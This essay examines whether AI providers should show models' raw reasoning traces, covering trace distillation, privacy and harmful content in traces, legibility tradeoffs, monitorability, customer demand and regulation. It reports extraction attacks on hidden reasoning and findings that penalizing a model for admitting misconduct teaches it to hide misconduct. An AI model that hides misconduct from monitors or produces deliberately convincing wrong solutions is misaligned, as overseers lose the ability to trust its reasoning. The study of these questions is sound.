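A hospital that tests its model for bias could also learn something from the raw traces, but most American providers don't show them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives reasons for hiding the traces of o1. OpenAI wanted to monitor the model's thoughts, and believed this would work only if it didn't train the model to make them acceptable to readers. It also didn't want users to see thoughts produced without that training. Its other reasons were user experience and "competitive advantage".

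OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces has disadvantages. To compensate, it provided summaries and trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. One disadvantage is that customers pay for text they can't see, which frustrated Willison in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

### Copying a model from its traces

Distillation works better with traces than with answers because traces contain more of the steps. A small model trained only on the answer "$100" learns the answer to one jacket problem. If it trains on the whole trace, it also learns to call the old price p, write 0.8p = 80 and check the result, steps that help with other problems.

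Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured the difference in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a stronger model's responses to 10,000 questions, then tested it on problems from India's engineering entrance exam. They trained a separate model to reconstruct plausible traces from the stronger model's answers and summaries. This second model learned what traces look like from a helper model with readable reasoning, either DeepSeek R1 or a much weaker related model.

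| What Qwen trained on | Exam score, copying R1 | Exam score, copying GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Answers | 21.6% | 27.6% |
| Summaries and answers | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| Reconstructed traces, weak helper | 36.3% | 31.6% |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as helper | 37.1% | 43.7% |
| Real traces | 43.7% | Hidden |

Training on real traces raised the score by 15 points, while training on answers alone lowered it. Hiding the traces therefore withholds the most useful training text. When the researchers copied R1, using the weak helper to reconstruct the traces recovered about half of the gain.

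The results for GPT-5.4 mini are less alarming than the paper's title. With the weak helper, reconstruction raised the score by only 3.3 points. With R1 as the helper, the score reached 43.7%, but Qwen got the same score by training on R1's own traces, which anyone can obtain. On a mathematics test, reconstruction did somewhat better than R1's traces (76.0% compared with 72.2%). GPT-5.4 mini is about as capable as R1 on these tests, so a copier had little to gain from reconstructing its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to be most useful when the hidden model is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the copier can read. The cost wouldn't deter a copier, since the 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini came to $173.28.

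Companies reported copying on a much larger scale in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. But MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges, and Anthropic reported that MiniMax was targeting coding and tool use, so the total greatly overstates the number of attempts to copy reasoning.

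These figures come from a competitor's own records. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory (2026). They named six companies, listed the extraction of reasoning among the advanced tactics, and called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategies. The published figures can't confirm that last claim because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, they don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation.

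Hiding traces hasn't stopped people from trying to copy them. Anthropic reported that Alibaba ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to a second-hand summary, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Neither model returns its raw traces. In August 2026, researchers reported that they could recover hidden reasoning through the interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have since fixed the problem, according to the discussion under Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026).

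Hiding reasoning is probably best understood as a way to make copying a model slower and less effective. How much this helps a provider depends on its lead over competitors, because a copier who can freely read the reasoning of an equally good model has little reason to steal the provider's.

### Private details and harmful text

A trace can also contain information the model correctly leaves out of its answer. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles with details such as age and health conditions, and the models had to decide which to share in situations like booking a restaurant table. The researchers told the models to use placeholders such as "<age>" in their reasoning, but the eight reasoning models wrote real details in between 19% and 78% of their traces. DeepSeek R1 followed the instruction most often, but it used a placeholder in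 only about 5% of traces.

When Green and colleagues lengthened three models' reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy score of the answers rose by about ten percentage points, but the share of traces containing private details also rose, by about 12 points. The models apparently became more cautious in their answers by going over the private details again in their reasoning.

Whether this does harm depends on who reads the trace. A user who sees her own age in it isn't harmed, but neither the restaurant nor a colleague who can open a shared assistant's logs should see it. Hiding the trace doesn't always keep the information private. In one case, R1 refused to reveal the user's age, then started reasoning again inside its answer and wrote that the user was 41.

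*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examined 4,000 pairs of traces and answers from agents that could piece together sensitive conclusions from scattered information. In 440 pairs (11%), only the trace revealed the conclusion. The answer revealed it in 3,257 pairs, so hiding every trace would have left most of the leaks in place.

Providers could remove private details from traces instead. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) tested several kinds of filter, and none worked best for every model. Green and colleagues found that replacing private details in the reasoning made agents less useful. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) had more success by getting models to leave personal details out as they reasoned. Instructions worked best for the strongest models, while weaker ones needed extra training. Neither approach made the models much less useful. But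 training a model to keep certain things out of its reasoning could also make the reasoning less informative to a monitor.

Harmful instructions cause a similar problem. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that discusses ways to hide mace from airport security in its trace, then refuses to explain how in its answer. AI judges classed 46% of the paper's 5,000 traces and 45% of the accompanying answers as unsafe. These totals don't show how often an unsafe trace came before a safe answer. They also don't reflect ordinary use, because more than half of the prompts were unsafe and two of the four models had been edited to suppress refusals. *ReasoningShield* (2025) found that unsafe traces usually come with unsafe answers and only occasionally with safe ones.

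A provider that shows its traces would have to check them before users read them, and existing filters work less well on traces than on answers. Wu and colleagues tested 18 filters using a score from 0 to 100 that rewards catching unsafe text without flagging safe text. The best filter did almost as well on traces (84) as on answers (86), but WildGuard, a weaker one, scored 60 on traces and 70 on answers.

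### Delay and clutter

Google gave a simpler reason for replacing raw traces with summaries in 2025. According to VentureBeat, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, told developers that the change made the Gemini app cleaner and that very few of its users read the thoughts. That is a good reason to put the trace behind a button, but it doesn't explain why users who press it should get a summary instead of the trace.

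Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the experiment with high-school graduates, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw traces. In one case, R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He suggested, as a cynical explanation, that OpenAI might have hidden its traces because people would notice how incoherent they were.

Summaries reduce the clutter, but a second model has to read the trace and write them. For GPT-5.4 mini, a summary is typically about 592 tokens long, roughly a quarter of the length of the trace, and would take about six seconds to write at 100 tokens per second. The summarizer can do most of this while the first model is still reasoning, so the user may notice only the delay for the last part. Showing the raw trace as the model writes it avoids this extra step, unless the provider has to filter the text first.

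### The temptation to tidy up

A company that shows its traces will also get complaints about them. One developer in the Google thread valued blunt remarks about users who were clearly wrong, but another customer might find such a remark insulting and post a screenshot of it. The company could easily prevent this by penalizing rude traces in training. The traces would become more polite, but the company would learn less from them about how the model responds to users' mistakes. Penalizing a model for admitting misconduct can even teach it to hide the misconduct, as The Decoder reported of OpenAI's experiments.

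OpenAI argued that hiding o1's traces would make them more useful for monitoring. If only the company reads the traces, it has less reason to make them presentable. It can train the summarizer to be polite without training the reasoning itself.

The argument is plausible, but OpenAI gave no example of a company that had tidied its traces because users could see them. A company could also publish raw traces with a warning and promise not to grade them, although outsiders would struggle to check that promise. Hiding traces doesn't guarantee that they go ungraded either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally graded reasoning that users couldn't see, as Redwood Research noted. As OpenAI itself said, its argument applies only if the hidden reasoning is faithful and legible.

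### Does making solutions easy to check reduce accuracy?

If developers leave the reasoning alone and train only for correct answers, the reasoning can become unreadable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues saw this at OpenAI when they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). The model's solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

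The researchers then trained the model to be checkable. Ideally, a checker should accept every correct solution (completeness) and reject every wrong one, however convincing (soundness). In the earlier formula, that means h = 1 and f = 0. Each round of training had two steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A large model, the prover, learns to convince the verifier in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for convincing solutions that are correct, and in the "sneaky" role for convincing solutions that are wrong.

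After each round, the prover's new solutions are added to the verifier's training data, so the verifier learns to resist better tricks. By the end, people could check the helpful solutions as easily as those from before the training, and the model was much more accurate, though still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two models' scores as 60% and 80%.

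A 20-point tax is large but could still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a wrong answer wastes five times as much time as a correct one saves. With a model that is right 80% of the time, a reader who accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones saves 0.31 hours per answer. If the reader still accepts 95% of correct answers from a model that is right 60% of the time, that model is better only if its clearer solutions reduce the share of wrong answers accepted to about 10% or less.

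Kim and Lee avoided almost all of the tax by using one model to solve the problem and another, a "translator", to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver was right on 57.0% of a set of school problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model that they trained in roughly the original way scored only 22.3%, but Kim and Lee point out that it couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment used Llama 2, which is very old by current standards, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

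The tradeoff between accuracy and legibility may be smaller for newer methods. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training only for correct answers lowered an automatic legibility score by just 2.1 points. A method that also used several "listener" models kept the score high, at 94.1.

A translation is a post-hoc explanation, because the solver already has its answer. It could help someone find a wrong step in a proof, but a company looking for misconduct would still need the original trace. Providers could leave the reasoning alone for monitoring and train the model to write a separate text that is easy to check. Current summaries are the closest thing to such a text, but they don't have to include enough detail for anyone to check the answer.

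### Showing more to some people

Summaries of a model's reasoning add little for copiers who already have its answers. When Zhang and colleagues copied GPT-5.4 mini with R1 as the helper, Qwen scored 41.6% on the entrance exam without summaries and 43.7% with them. A provider that sells answers therefore has only a weak reason to withhold summaries. More detailed summaries might help copiers more, but the experiment didn't test this.

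Independent auditors can read raw traces without publishing them, which avoids most of the problems with copying and clutter. They are well placed to check a company's claims about its models, and Redwood has invited other AI companies to send it documents like the one it reviewed for OpenAI. But an auditor won't find the ambiguous sentence in a shop's refund instructions, so the shop's developer needs to be able to read the trace too.

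VentureBeat suggested a "developer mode" that would restore raw traces for developers while keeping the ordinary app uncluttered, but people who want to copy the model could sign up as developers too. Kilpatrick told developers in 2025 that restoring the traces in AI Studio was "something we can explore", yet Google's API still returns only summaries at the end of 2026.

Vetting developers would help, but impostors also target vetted programmes. According to Anthropic, people trying to copy its models most often set up fraudulent accounts through its education, security research and start-up programmes, and it has tightened the checks on all three.

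Providers could limit the number of traces they show, since copiers need far more of them than ordinary developers do. Qwen's exam score rose from 38.8% with 5,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini to 43.7% with 10,000, whereas someone repairing a refund agent may need only a few dozen traces. A limit of 50 per account would be enough for the repair, but Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which could collect a million traces at that limit. A limit for each verified company would be harder to evade, though it would exclude hobbyists without a company.

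## Does visible reasoning change which product people choose?

Customers who want raw reasoning traces can switch to a company that provides them, and if many did, hiding the reasoning would cost a provider money. Customers have complained when reasoning disappeared, and some have threatened to leave. It is much harder to show that anyone left for that reason, because in every well-known case something else customers care about changed at about the same time.

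### Saying, opening and buying

What people say about visible reasoning can differ from how often they open it, and both can differ from which product they choose. Someone might praise it in a survey, never open it, and choose a chatbot because it is free. A programmer might open it only once a month, when something breaks, but still cancel a subscription if the product stopped showing it.

Most of the 16 chatbot users whom Pang and colleagues interviewed rarely or never read the reasoning, but most said they would want to double-check it if they were asking for advice about their own lives. One thought that reading it might not be practical "in every case". These answers don't show whether users would pay for visible reasoning.

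The best evidence would come from a provider that showed the reasoning to a random half of its new subscribers and counted how many in each half renewed. Suppose 5,000 people saw it and 5,000 didn't, and after three months 80% of the first group and 78% of the second were still paying. A difference that large would probably not be due to chance, and the reasoning would be the only plausible cause. Providers could easily run this test, but there seems to be no published example.

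Without a random split, researchers can compare a product that hid its reasoning with a similar one that didn't:

effect on usage = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

- A₀ and A₁ are the numbers of people using the first product before and after it hid the reasoning.
- B₀ and B₁ are the numbers using the other product at the same times.

Suppose a coding tool grows from 100,000 users to 110,000 after hiding its reasoning, while a rival grows from 100,000 to 125,000. The formula gives a loss of 15,000 users, so a product can keep growing even if hiding the reasoning hurts it. The estimate assumes that the two products would otherwise have grown equally. That assumption fails if either company also changes its price or releases a better model.

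### DeepSeek's rise and OpenAI's response

DeepSeek is the product whose success is easiest to attribute to visible reasoning. Its R1 model displayed its full reasoning trace, unlike OpenAI's o1. According to Similarweb figures in TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*, DeepSeek's website went from 88,200 visits a day in early November 2024 to 8.2 million on 25 January 2025, just after R1's release, which put it ahead of Gemini. The DeepSeek app also replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store.

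R1 was also far cheaper. DeepSeek's app offered it free and without limits (Jiang, *Chinese AI disrupter DeepSeek claims top spot in US App Store*). Programmers paid over 90% less for output from R1 than from o1 (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, *DeepSeek Debrief*, 2025). The website's traffic had already grown elevenfold by 29 December, three weeks before R1 came out, although the much larger increase came afterwards.

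App reviews give some idea of what people liked about DeepSeek. In *This Is What Users Really Think About DeepSeek, China's ChatGPT Rival*, Ariel analysed reviews for the app-data company Appfigures in February 2025. Among DeepSeek's positive reviews, 29% mentioned ease of use, 21% praised its speed and 14% mentioned switching from ChatGPT to save money. Visible reasoning isn't among the themes, though some reviewers may have had it in mind when they called the app helpful. *Benchmarking ChatGPT and DeepSeek in April 2025* lists common words in DeepSeek's positive reviews, including "free", "good" and "amazing". These words don't refer specifically to the reasoning either.

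DeepSeek's later decline is better evidence, because it happened while DeepSeek was still showing its traces. Its site peaked at more than 40 million visits a day in early 2025, and by January 2026 it had 3.3% of worldwide traffic to AI chatbots and similar sites, according to Similarweb figures that AIgazine published. These figures probably understate its total use, since Western firms track Chinese users poorly.

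Programmers also moved, from DeepSeek's own service to other companies that hosted its models. Zhou and colleagues found that use of R1 and V3 on other companies' servers had grown nearly twentyfold by July 2025, while DeepSeek's own share of the tokens kept falling. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can return the same reasoning traces, so visible reasoning can't explain why people preferred the other hosts. Zhou and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to waiting time. DeepSeek kept its price low by making customers wait many seconds for the first token, and its input limit was lower than most competitors'. Customers could get the same model almost immediately elsewhere, often for a little more money.

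DeepSeek's R1 did change how much reasoning OpenAI showed. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said DeepSeek had pushed the company towards revealing more, according to Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), a reposted news report. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that "at least power users" wanted to see the full reasoning but that showing it would help competitors copy the model. Within a week, OpenAI introduced fuller summaries of its new o3-mini model's reasoning.

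TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quotes OpenAI as saying that, according to its users, understanding the reasoning "helps build trust in its answers". Mezha (2025) quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who recalled that seeing the reasoning live was usually the "aha" moment for people the company briefed before o1's release. OpenAI has access to its own usage data and evidently thought the display was worth improving. But nobody can separate the new display's effect on ChatGPT's popularity from that of o3-mini itself, which had come out a week earlier and was available to free users. OpenAI also responded to cheaper competition, and by July it had cut the price of its flagship model by 80%.

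Some customers weren't satisfied. TechRadar quotes one who called the new display "still a summary" and disappointing, and another who found the reasoning "more endearing and funny than the stiff response". The second customer's reason for enjoying the product had nothing to do with checking answers.

### Gemini after the raw traces disappeared

In May 2025, Google replaced the raw traces in AI Studio with summaries. This looks like a cleaner test because it took away something people were already using. Some developers threatened to leave. According to VentureBeat, visible traces had been one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's key advantages over o1 and o3, and it predicted an opening for open-weight alternatives such as R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

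Users do not appear to have left Gemini in large numbers after the change. In January 2025, Similarweb counted 7.1 million daily visits to Gemini and 99.3 million to ChatGPT, so Gemini's traffic was about 7% of ChatGPT's. A year later, eight months after the change, Gemini had about 22% of worldwide traffic and ChatGPT had 64.6%, which put Gemini at about 34% of ChatGPT's traffic.

These figures can't settle the question. The people who complained were developers, who are a minority of a chatbot's visitors, so the traffic wouldn't have visibly changed if 10,000 of them had moved to another company. Google also released better models throughout the year, which could easily have outweighed the loss of the traces.

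The change was also smaller than the thread's title, *Massive Regression*, suggests. Logan Kilpatrick, the Google product manager, explained in the thread that the API had not returned raw thoughts for the previous few months. Software that relied on the API therefore lost nothing in May and stood to gain summaries. Only developers working in AI Studio lost the traces.

Kilpatrick also acknowledged many reports that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had become worse at certain tasks. He insisted that the summaries couldn't be responsible, since the model still reasoned in full before its reasoning was summarized. A developer who switched away from Google that month might have been reacting to worse answers, missing traces or a change made without warning. In *Massive Regression*, another Google product manager promised earlier notice of future changes, but on the missing traces only asked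 developers to help improve the summaries.

### Claude Code and the missing thinking

The same confusion between hidden reasoning and worse work became much more serious at Anthropic in 2026. Its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped displaying the model's reasoning by default. Around the same time, customers began to complain that the agent's work had got worse.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, made the most detailed complaint after analysing her team's logs. *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget* (Paxton) reports that the logs covered 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. The share of hidden blocks rose from 1.5% to 100% in about a week. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports Laurenzo's finding that Claude had gone from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost at once. It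 also made more mistakes and needed more corrections. Laurenzo linked this to a fall in the depth of Claude's thinking, which she estimated had dropped by about 67% by late February.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the change to the display didn't affect how the model reasoned. He said the tool responded faster because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries, and that customers could turn them back on. He also suspected that the change had misled Laurenzo, because the logs on a customer's computer no longer contained any reasoning, even when Claude had done some.

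Hidden reasoning probably could distort the logs, as Cherny said, but the customers were right that something had gone wrong. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which identified three causes of the decline. The table lists them with two earlier changes that Cherny had mentioned.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened to it | Among Anthropic's three causes? |
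|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 decides for itself how long to reason | Customers can turn it off | No |
| 12 February, the date in the setting's name | Claude Code hides the reasoning | Customers can restore summaries | No |
| 4 March | Default effort falls from high to medium | Anthropic reversed it on 7 April | Yes |
| 26 March | A bug keeps deleting earlier reasoning after a session has been idle for an hour | Anthropic fixed it on 10 April | Yes |
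| 16 April | An instruction limits text between tool calls to 25 words | Anthropic removed it on 20 April | Yes |

Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, when a customer returned to an idle session, but the bug made the software keep deleting it at every turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. Customers who saw only the results accurately described the model as forgetful.

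Anthropic explained that the change to the display also suppressed this bug in most command-line sessions, so the company's own testers missed it. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

The earliest of the three causes Anthropic gave dates from 4 March, so they don't explain the fall in thinking depth that Laurenzo had reported by late February. The logs may have been misleading, as Cherny suspected, or thinking depth may have fallen because of the February change that let Opus set the length of its own reasoning. A customer with raw traces could have found out by measuring their length. So when the reasoning disappeared, customers lost one way to check whether they were still getting the same product.

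Longport reports that Laurenzo's team switched to another provider, and other customers told the press that they had cancelled. Laurenzo's stated reason was that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering, so we can't tell from her team's switch how much the hidden reasoning mattered on its own. Customers had other reasons to leave too. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes outages, tighter usage limits and changes that customers regarded as hidden price increases. OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, was also becoming popular.

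Despite all this, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April. According to Nolan, some of that growth came from people who switched to Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. As in the example of the coding tool, growth this fast could hide the loss of many customers who cared about the reasoning.

Anthropic restored the higher effort setting, fixed the bug and removed the word limit, but in its explanation it did not announce that it would show the reasoning by default again. This suggests it thought those three problems, rather than the change to the display, were driving customers away.

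### The reception of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told reporters that the model was harder to monitor and called the decline in monitorability serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Buyers had an unusually good reason to care about this because OpenAI had disclosed the breach at Hugging Face in July.

Many users were delighted with Astra all the same, and Semafor reported that fans admired its ability to complete tasks with very little human involvement. This is almost the opposite of wanting to read every step. A customer who asks an agent to fill out a tax return while they do something else may value a readable trace after a mistake, but they chose the product partly to avoid supervising it.

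Astra is a poor test of demand for visible reasoning, though, because customers saw little change. OpenAI had never shown them its models' raw traces. The reasoning became less useful to OpenAI's own monitors, but few buyers could judge that for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that under the EU's code of practice, developers report on monitorability to a regulator, the AI Office. Such a report may protect the public, but it doesn't help customers compare products.

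The model was also much more capable than its predecessors, and Anthropic, Meta and Google updated their leading models in the same week. Fortune (2026) also reported that the design attributed to Astra would use less computing power per request, when many businesses were complaining about the cost of advanced models. Even detailed sales figures for that month would combine the effects of all these factors.

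### How many people read the reasoning?

Two providers have justified hiding their models' reasoning by saying that few people read it. Kilpatrick wrote that the percentage of people who read the thoughts in the Gemini app, or ever would, was "very small". Cherny wrote that Claude Code hides the thinking "since most people don't look at it". Cherny's statement is more surprising, because Claude Code's customers are mostly programmers, who have more use for a trace than the average chatbot user.

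Both men can probably see data that outsiders can't, and Pang and colleagues' small study is consistent with what they said. But both were defending an unpopular decision that suited their employers. Hiding the reasoning makes a model harder to copy, and Anthropic no longer had to write as many summaries. Neither man published a figure, so "very small" could mean 0.1% or 5%.

Even a tiny share of users can be a lot of people. Nolan reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in April 2026, so if 1% of them read the reasoning, it would have nine million readers. Some groups also differ from the average, as Kilpatrick recognized. He limited his claim to the Gemini app, said that the developers' case for raw thoughts made "perfect sense", and could imagine that every AI system would eventually need them as models did more complicated work.

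Companies could publish more useful numbers without revealing trade secrets. Google could report how many people open the reasoning summary for an answer they then correct. Anthropic could report how many customers turned the summaries back on after it hid them.

A low number would still need careful interpretation, because people rarely change a default. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's effort setting, it added notices and a selector so that customers could raise it. Most kept the lower setting, but so many complained about the results that Anthropic reversed the change. One customer on Hacker News hadn't noticed the new default until the work got worse, and estimated that repairing the damage took a day. People who leave the reasoning hidden may also not know that they can see it.

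### What do choice experiments and sales data add?

None of the four episodes varied the explanation while holding the product's quality constant, but an experiment can. The closest experiment that involved prices predates reasoning models. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people playing an investment game received free advice and later had to decide how much to pay for it. Those whose AI adviser explained its advice offered an average of 1.774 game coins, 76.5% more than the 1.005 offered by those whose AI adviser gave no explanation.

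That is a large difference, and it measures what people were willing to pay rather than what they said they liked. But the explanations were short texts, not reasoning traces. A general description of the adviser and an explanation based on its performance both clearly raised the price people would pay. The increase was only marginally significant for explanations based on features, which are probably the closest to reasons for a particular recommendation. The paper concludes that simple, short explanations worked best. If this carries over to language models, a good summary would sell better than a raw trace of several thousand tokens.

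A higher price also doesn't prove that a product is better. A company could profit from an explanation that makes its customers worse at spotting mistakes. Post-hoc explanations may have had this effect on the high-school graduates.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) has a design that would suit this question well. Each participant chose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly assigned features. For example, one system might wrongly reject about 10% of qualified applicants without explaining its decisions, while the other wrongly rejects about 30% but gives a meaningful explanation. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how many extra errors people will accept to get an explanation. Researchers could offer programmers the same kind of choice between coding tools, varying the price, the error rate, the speed and whether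 the tool shows its raw reasoning, a summary of it or neither.

Surveys of business buyers would be less reliable than such an experiment but more reliable than forum posts. There seems to be no independent survey in which they rank visible reasoning against price and accuracy. Surveys by companies that sell monitoring or transparency tools wouldn't be independent, since those companies benefit if buyers say visible reasoning matters.

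Sales data are closer to real decisions. OpenRouter is a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts its weekly volume at 164 trillion tokens in October 2026, up from 12 billion in February 2024. About half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies are for programming. Customers can switch models by editing one line of code, so a strong preference for visible reasoning should appear quickly in these figures.

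Open-weight models, whose traces anyone can read, earn only about 15% of the money spent on OpenRouter, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). Their share of the tokens is roughly three times as large, as one would expect if people used them mainly for cheap, high-volume work. *State of AI* (2026) similarly concludes that proprietary models handle the more valuable tasks. It also finds that a model priced 10% lower gets only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it doesn't show how customers would react if one model's price fell. Still, many customers pay far more for models whose raw reasoning they can't read.

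People who choose closed models may do so reluctantly. A programmer might value a visible reasoning trace at $50 a month and still choose a closed model that saves $500 worth of time. Visible reasoning could therefore be worth something to buyers, even though low sales of open-weight models show that it doesn't outweigh everything else.

Customers also switch models less than they could. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used at least two models in the latest month it covers, and that the typical application sent all its tokens to one. An annoyed customer may stay for months because testing a new model takes work.

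OpenRouter's figures couldn't have shown the direct effect of the changes at Google and Anthropic, because Google had already removed raw thoughts from its API and Anthropic's change applied to the display in Claude Code. To measure that effect, a researcher would need an existing model whose API stopped returning its reasoning on a known date, with no new version or price change at the same time. Such dates are rare because companies usually change the display along with the model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7.

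### What does raw access cost in capability?

Customers who insist on raw traces usually have to choose an open-weight model, whose capabilities are roughly three months behind those of the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 368.

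The lag a customer accepts by choosing an open model depends on which open models it can use. A company that will only run an American model would have to choose Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. The lag also depends on the date, because it grows until the model's maker releases a new one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. R1, which made visible reasoning famous, was 130 days behind at its release.

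Other measures give different results. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported the model's score on another index from the firm whose scores Raschka used. It scored 55 at its launch in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. For some tasks, a customer may not have to give up any performance.

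Models that show their raw reasoning are currently cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Customers can also run it on their own hardware, which keeps confidential documents in the building. A hospital that runs Kimi for these reasons gets the reasoning traces whether or not it wants them, so we can't infer a demand for visible reasoning from the sales of open-weight models.

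The earlier formula can show when the trade makes sense. Suppose a closed model is right 92% of the time and an open one 90%. These figures are invented, since a gap in months doesn't convert neatly into accuracy. As before, accepting a correct answer saves an hour and accepting a wrong one wastes five. Someone who accepts every answer from the closed model saves 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52 hours per answer. Suppose someone using the open model spends three minutes reading each trace and accepts 95% of the correct answers. They save more time than the closed model's user only if they accept fewer than 57% of the wrong answers.

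The better reader in the earlier example, who accepts 40%, should therefore choose the open model. The high-school graduates, who accepted 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones after reading raw traces, would save only 0.355 hours and should choose the closed model. So a small gap in capability can outweigh the benefit of the trace for people who read it poorly. Anyone who can get most of that benefit from a closed model's summary has even less reason to switch to an open model.

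### Buyers who have to explain a decision

Hospitals, banks and employers may have to consider the law as well as their own preferences. A law requiring reasoning traces would create demand for them even among buyers who didn't want to read them. American and European rules require some explanations, but a trace alone probably wouldn't satisfy either set of rules.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. Exempt software can reach hospitals without the FDA's review,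 which gives vendors a strong commercial reason to have their software explain its recommendations.

Under the FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, the vendor should describe in plain language what the software is for, what data and methods it is based on, and how well it performed in testing. The clinician also needs the relevant facts about the patient and needs to know if anything important is missing. A trace might include some of those facts and name a treatment guideline, but a doctor can't learn from it how the vendor validated the product. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may also not have time to review a long trace.

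If "basis" means the medical grounds for a recommendation, a short post-hoc explanation with links to the evidence could serve better than a raw trace, because the doctor can check it without knowing how the model reached its answer. If it means the factors that influenced the software's output, the text has to reflect them faithfully. The medical models that Bürger and colleagues tested used a patient's sex and almost never mentioned it, so a doctor who read their traces would have reviewed an incomplete basis. Step-by-step explanations also didn't make the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study any better at rejecting bad advice.

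Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, someone subject to a significant decision made entirely by a machine has the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

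The court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. It also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A raw trace of several thousand tokens would probably fail for the same reason. A summary would be easier to understand, but it would not meet the first requirement if it left out a factor that decided the outcome.

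The court also suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank could do this with a language model by rerunning an application with one detail changed. If the model rejects an applicant who earns €2,000 a month and reliably approves the same application at €2,400, the bank can tell the applicant so. Like the hospital's test for bias, this doesn't require a trace.

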